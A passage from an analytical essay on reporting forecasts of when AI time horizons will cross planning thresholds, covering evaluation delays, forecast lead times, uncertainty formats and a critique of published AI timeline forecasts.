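With a doubling time of 3.6 months, 11 months is about three doublings, so the trigger is about an eighth of the threshold. For tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours), the trigger is about 240 hours, or about 145 if the doubling time is 2.9 months. For month-long tasks (167 hours), it is 20 hours, which the newest models have passed if press reports of a 40-hour horizon are right. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, but a measure that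 has to be in place by then needs an earlier trigger.

### Measurement delay

METR says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first set up access to the model and use a small set of tasks to choose the software that gives it tools. They then run the model six times on each task in the main suite. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but in practice the work takes longer because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing, and people have to review any suspected cheating.

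The wait until publication is often longer. Comparing METR's log of updates with the models' release dates gives these delays:

| Model | Release | Added to METR's chart | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
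| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |

The median is 25 days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, about 11 weeks before Kinniment and colleagues published their update. Two months is therefore a fairly cautious allowance for a model that METR does measure.

METR also skips some models, and tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable ones. In September 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models with no time-horizon estimate. If the evaluator skips the model that crosses the threshold, it doesn't detect the crossing until it measures a later model. With frontier models arriving every three months and one in three going unmeasured, skipping models adds an average of 1.5 months to the delay.

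A saturated task suite can keep a threshold crossing undetected for longer. There was no reliable public measurement for thresholds above 16 hours from METR's notice of 8 May 2026 until its update of 20 November, more than six months later. If the frontier time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have more than tripled in that time.

Developers also have stronger models than the public does. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, but 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's investigators saw test scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public one. If the concern is what a company can do with AI in its own research, the delay has to include the months between a model's first internal use and its release. In the invented example, three more months of delay would remove the whole cautious lead time.

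### Maximum useful distance

A well-calibrated forecast can still be useless if it extends too far ahead. The maximum useful distance is the forecast distance at which the prediction interval is either no narrower than that of a forecast that ignores the recent trend, or too wide to help choose between the responses under consideration.

A forecaster can estimate an indicator's usable lead time from past forecast errors. They use the recent trend to forecast past dates from only earlier data, then forecast the same dates with a benchmark that ignores the recent trend, such as average growth over the whole record. The recent trend stops being useful at the lead time where its typical error is no longer smaller than the benchmark's. It also stops being useful once the 80% interval calculated from its errors is wider than the gap between the levels that call for different responses.

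As a small example, the table uses the best scores on Epoch AI's index at six-month intervals from July 2022 to January 2026. The forecasts start in July 2023, when a year of growth data was available.

| Forecast distance | Typical error, repeating the past year's growth | Typical error, average growth since July 2022 | Typical error, assuming no growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.0 points | 3.9 points | 6.5 points |
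| 12 months | 7.2 points | 7.7 points | 13.4 points |

Both growth forecasts were much more accurate than assuming no growth, but that is a weak benchmark for an index that has risen almost continuously. The recent trend was no more accurate than the long-run average at six months and only slightly more accurate at twelve. Five overlapping errors at one distance and four at the other are too little evidence to settle whether the recent trend helps, but a forecaster who relies on it shouldn't claim that its record shows an advantage.

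The other test needs a unit that matches the decision. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the typical error is 0.8 doublings at six months and 1.4 at twelve, and the full 80% intervals are 2.0 and 3.7 doublings wide. Time horizons of a working month and a working year are 3.6 doublings apart. A forecast made six months ahead is usually precise enough to show which of the two is nearer, but the interval for a forecast made a year ahead can contain both. The maximum useful lead time for a decision that depends on this distinction is therefore just under a year. A working week and a working month are only 2.1 doublings apart, so the maximum for distinguishing them is about six months.

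The usable lead time is longer for a coarser decision. A decision that only requires telling month-long tasks from tasks of 125 working years can tolerate a prediction interval 10.5 doublings wide. If errors grow as they did for the 53 technologies, and the slope is estimated from two six-month steps, the interval reaches that width after about four years. This estimate assumes no break in the trend, so it is probably too long.

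### Choosing a format

The invented forecast looks very different depending on how the forecaster presents it.

| Format | The invented forecast | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Single date | 24 months | Median lead time only |
| Date range | 14 to 41 months (80%) | Cautious lead time |
| Chances by fixed dates | 5% by 12 months, 50% by 24, 83% by 36, 95% by 48 | Approximate risk of any start date |
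| Separate curves (80% each) | Straight line: 18 to 47 months; superexponential: 12 to 32 | Which curve causes the early dates |
| Fan chart | Shaded bands for the time horizon at each date | Range of capability at each date |

The Bank of England made the fan chart famous by using it for inflation forecasts from 1996. In the original version, the dark central band held 10% of the probability and each pair of lighter bands added another 10%, up to 90%. The bands could be lopsided when the Bank's policymakers thought the risks were greater on one side.

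A fan chart suits questions about the level on a given date, which readers answer by reading vertically, but finding lead time means reading horizontally from the threshold. The upper edge of the fan, where growth is fastest, gives the early crossing date, so a reader who takes the lower edge as the cautious one will get the latest date. Because each band applies to one date at a time, the chance that the whole future path stays inside an 80% fan is less than 80%. Chatfield also found that calculated intervals tend to be too narrow, so a smoothly shaded fan can make an overconfident model look precise.

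The best main format for planning is the probability of reaching the threshold by fixed dates. This format can include the chance of never reaching the threshold, and planners can compare the probabilities with the date when a response would be ready. The separate curves should appear alongside them, as Draper recommended. A fan chart is a useful illustration, and a single date should always appear with its range.

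### How published forecasts compare

METR's statements vary in how well they report uncertainty. Its original paper gave intervals and listed what they omitted, but Marcus complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that METR's blog and tweets dropped the paper's qualifications. In April 2026, Lee noted that the very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 appeared when a reader hovered over its dot on the chart. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, one of the paper's main authors gave 2030, without a range, as the date for month-long tasks. The paper's central estimate had been mid-2029, and the current trend points to 2027.

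METR's November assessment of Anthropic is better because it gives a central estimate, an interval for sampling error and a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for everything else METR was unsure of, so readers can see how much of the uncertainty came from judgement. But METR measures past progress and does not publish a regular forecast with percentiles, so readers who want a lead time have to calculate it themselves.

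The AI Futures Project's updates are closer to complete forecasts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and explained why. The reasons included a shorter doubling time, which Kokotajlo cut from 5.5 months to 4 in his estimate, and a lower threshold, as he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At 4 months per doubling, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months. A reader who saw only the new median could have attributed the whole change to faster progress.

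In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they were "somewhat more confident" because their model and evidence had improved. They also wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, and they added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Less than three months later, they were very surprised by METR's findings, which they said implied that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They reported that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

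That figure is useful evidence of past coverage, and publishing it is good practice. The miss is uncertain, though, because the 1.7 comes from METR's central estimate. If 80% of the acceleration is due to AI, the low end of METR's range implies a speed-up of only 1.24. Naam also reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which would leave less of it due to AI.

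The November update gives forecasts from several methods for when an AI could replace a company's human researchers, with medians ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. A nine-month response starting on 10 November 2026 would finish about six months after the earliest median and about ten months before the latest, without allowing for measurement delay. The spread of medians is not a prediction interval, because each median has its own uncertainty and several rely on the same evidence from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, which is a form planners can use.

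Their title, however, says that the intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in capability as AI improves AI) looks likely in 2027, and the condition that nobody deliberately slows development appears only in the text. Mother Jones quoted a similar sentence from Kokotajlo without the condition or a range. The headline sentence should include conditions and probabilities because that is the part people repeat.

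The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an independent expert assessment backed by 30 countries, treats everything from a plateau to rapid acceleration as possible. That fairly describes the evidence on the shape of the capability curve, but a planner can't calculate a lead time from this range without probabilities. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) went slightly further by calling continued improvement more likely than a plateau.

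They wrote that article to explain why the previous edition needed an update within the year. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a figure in an annual report is too low by a factor of about ten when the next edition appears. Sarma and colleagues also consider annual assessments too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. A forecaster should revise at least once per doubling, currently about every quarter.

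### Do wide ranges get ignored?

A common objection to publishing wide ranges is that officials will ignore them or conclude that the forecasters know nothing. The Bank of England's experience gives this objection some support. A 2024 review by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended that the Bank drop its fan charts, partly because they conveyed little useful information and received little public attention.

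Sarma and colleagues argue that decision makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts do not show how a decision would affect the outcome. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether acting would change that chance, and narrowing the range would not solve this. Usable lead time gives the official a deadline for starting. For example, a range of 14 to 41 months becomes "start within three months to keep the risk of being late at 10%". The wider the early side of the range, the earlier that deadline, so uncertainty becomes a reason to act sooner.

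A planner who is given only a single date, such as 2027, may also have no fallback if the event comes in 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that small changes in growth dramatically change when things happen, and that a plan is bad if it requires events to come after 2027 or fails if they do. He put the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that others were treating that outcome as the baseline.

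The objection is right about ranges with no probabilities, such as "next year, or possibly never," which don't help anyone schedule work. Beyond the maximum useful distance, a forecaster should stop giving dates and describe the scenarios a plan has to work in.

### A checklist for reporting

A forecast of a crossing date should state:

- **Data cut-off:** the release date of the newest model, and any notable models without a measurement.
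- **Threshold:** the success rate, the task suite and the number of hours in a "month". The kind of work matters too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives agents' success rates as 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure.
- **Curves and weights:** each curve's own dates, and who chose the weights.
- **Probabilities:** the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles or the chances by fixed dates, with the chance of never crossing.
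- **Omissions:** what the interval leaves out, with a size where someone has estimated it. ErnestScribbler found, for instance, that counting uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals for single models' horizons by 14%. Nguyen and Fithian recommend showing diagnostic plots with time horizons, so that readers can check whether human time still tracks difficulty for AI.
- **Past coverage:** how many earlier intervals contained the outcome, at what distance, and on which side the misses fell.
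- **Lead time:** the delay, the preparation time and the latest start date.
- **Revision:** a date before the latest start date, and an event that would bring it forward.

Applied to the invented forecast, with invented dates and hindcasts, the report could read:

> We published this forecast on 1 March 2030, using models released up to 1 January 2030. The threshold is a 50% time horizon of 2,000 working hours on software tasks that a program can score. If nobody deliberately slows AI development, there is a 10% chance that a public model will cross it by 1 March 2031, a 50% chance by 1 January 2032 and a 90% chance by 1 June 2033. These dates give equal weight, by our judgement, to a straight line (median June 2032) and a superexponential curve (median September 2031). They leave out unreleased models, errors common to the whole task suite and the possibility that growth levels off. In nine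 overlapping hindcasts one year ahead, six outcomes fell inside our 80% intervals and three came earlier than the intervals allowed, so the chance of an early crossing is probably higher than we state. We have no hindcasts for two years ahead. A response that takes nine months must start by 1 June 2030 to be ready by the 10% date, or by 1 April 2031 to be ready by the 50% date. We will revise this forecast on 1 May 2030, or sooner if a new model doubles the longest measured time horizon.
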